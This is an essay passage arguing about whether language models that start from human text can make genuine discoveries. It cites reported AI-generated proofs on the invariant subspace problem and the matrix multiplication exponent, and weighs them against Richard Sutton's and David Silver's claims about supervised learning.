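Systems that started from human text have solved problems that no human had solved. In December 2026, Anthropic's model Claude settled the *invariant subspace problem*, which had been open for decades, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026). An operator transforms the vectors of a space, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. When a globe turns on its axis, for example, the line through the poles is invariant. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

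The answer is no. A five-page paper signed by Claude proves this by constructing an operator that has none. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

A month earlier, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices therefore takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can do substantially better. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to be 2. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it themselves. The November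 paper adds the proof that no method can beat it, and the exponent is formalised in the proof checker Lean.

Claude and OpenAI's models are language models, which learn from human text before any reinforcement learning. Starting this way did not confine them to human knowledge. In the case of matrix multiplication, many experts expected the answer to be 2, and a model that had only learned to repeat the most common opinion would have given that answer, but these models reached a different one.

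Starting from human data probably helped a great deal with these proofs, because mathematicians had already defined the problems and developed the surrounding theory. In the 1980s, for instance, Per Enflo and Charles Read published examples of operators without invariant subspaces in other infinite-dimensional spaces, and a model trained on mathematical papers could draw on work like theirs. The proofs don't show that human data was necessary. A system that started with only axioms might reach the same results, but it would have to develop much of the theory itself and would have no particular reason to work on these problems.

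The proofs also don't show that another kind of start wouldn't lead further. AlphaGo Master, which began with human games, went far beyond human play and still lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero. Someone who had seen only Master's games against people would have had no sign that a stronger program was possible. A different start could likewise lead to systems stronger than today's language models, but so far no comparably funded system without human text has had time to produce results to compare with theirs.

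### Would Sutton have to change his mind?

Sutton could reply that neither proof contradicts him, because his claim is only about supervised learning. In his talk he already lists AlphaGo, AlphaProof and the programming system Claude Code among the systems that have found things both novel and good, and he adds that some language models have also gone beyond supervised learning. Proving a theorem is a clear objective, because each step is either valid or not. If a model proposes many arguments, tests them and builds on those that pass, it follows his three steps.

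It's a fair reply, although formally checking a finished proof doesn't reveal how the model searched for it. But the reply makes the claim much narrower than "generative AI cannot discover anything" suggests. Developers now routinely train language models by reinforcement learning and let them run programs and check results, so Sutton's argument applies in full only to models with neither this training nor these tools. His objection that the models stop learning after training still applies to most of them.

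The exception also suggests that pure imitation is limited by the lack of a test for its results, rather than by its use of human data. Suppose a base model trained only to imitate people writes a million attempted proofs, and a program keeps the one that is valid. All of the model's training data came from people, yet the whole process meets Sutton's definition of discovery. Sutton also says that the search for new ideas should be partly informed, since a good scientist doesn't choose theories at random, and human text is one way to inform it.

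Silver expects the whole approach based on language models to fall short of superintelligence, which is harder to reconcile with the proofs. The proofs weaken the reason he gives, since these models have produced knowledge that was not in the text they were trained on. Two theorems can't refute his prediction, though, because it concerns abilities far broader than mathematics.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a program can check a proof that no person would have thought of. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* calls it an open question how far such systems can go beyond programming, games and other tasks with clear tests. In medicine or education, testing a new idea may take years, and developers may have to rely on human judges in the meantime. A system trained on their judgments could be limited to ideas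 that people can already recognise as good, even if it started without human data.
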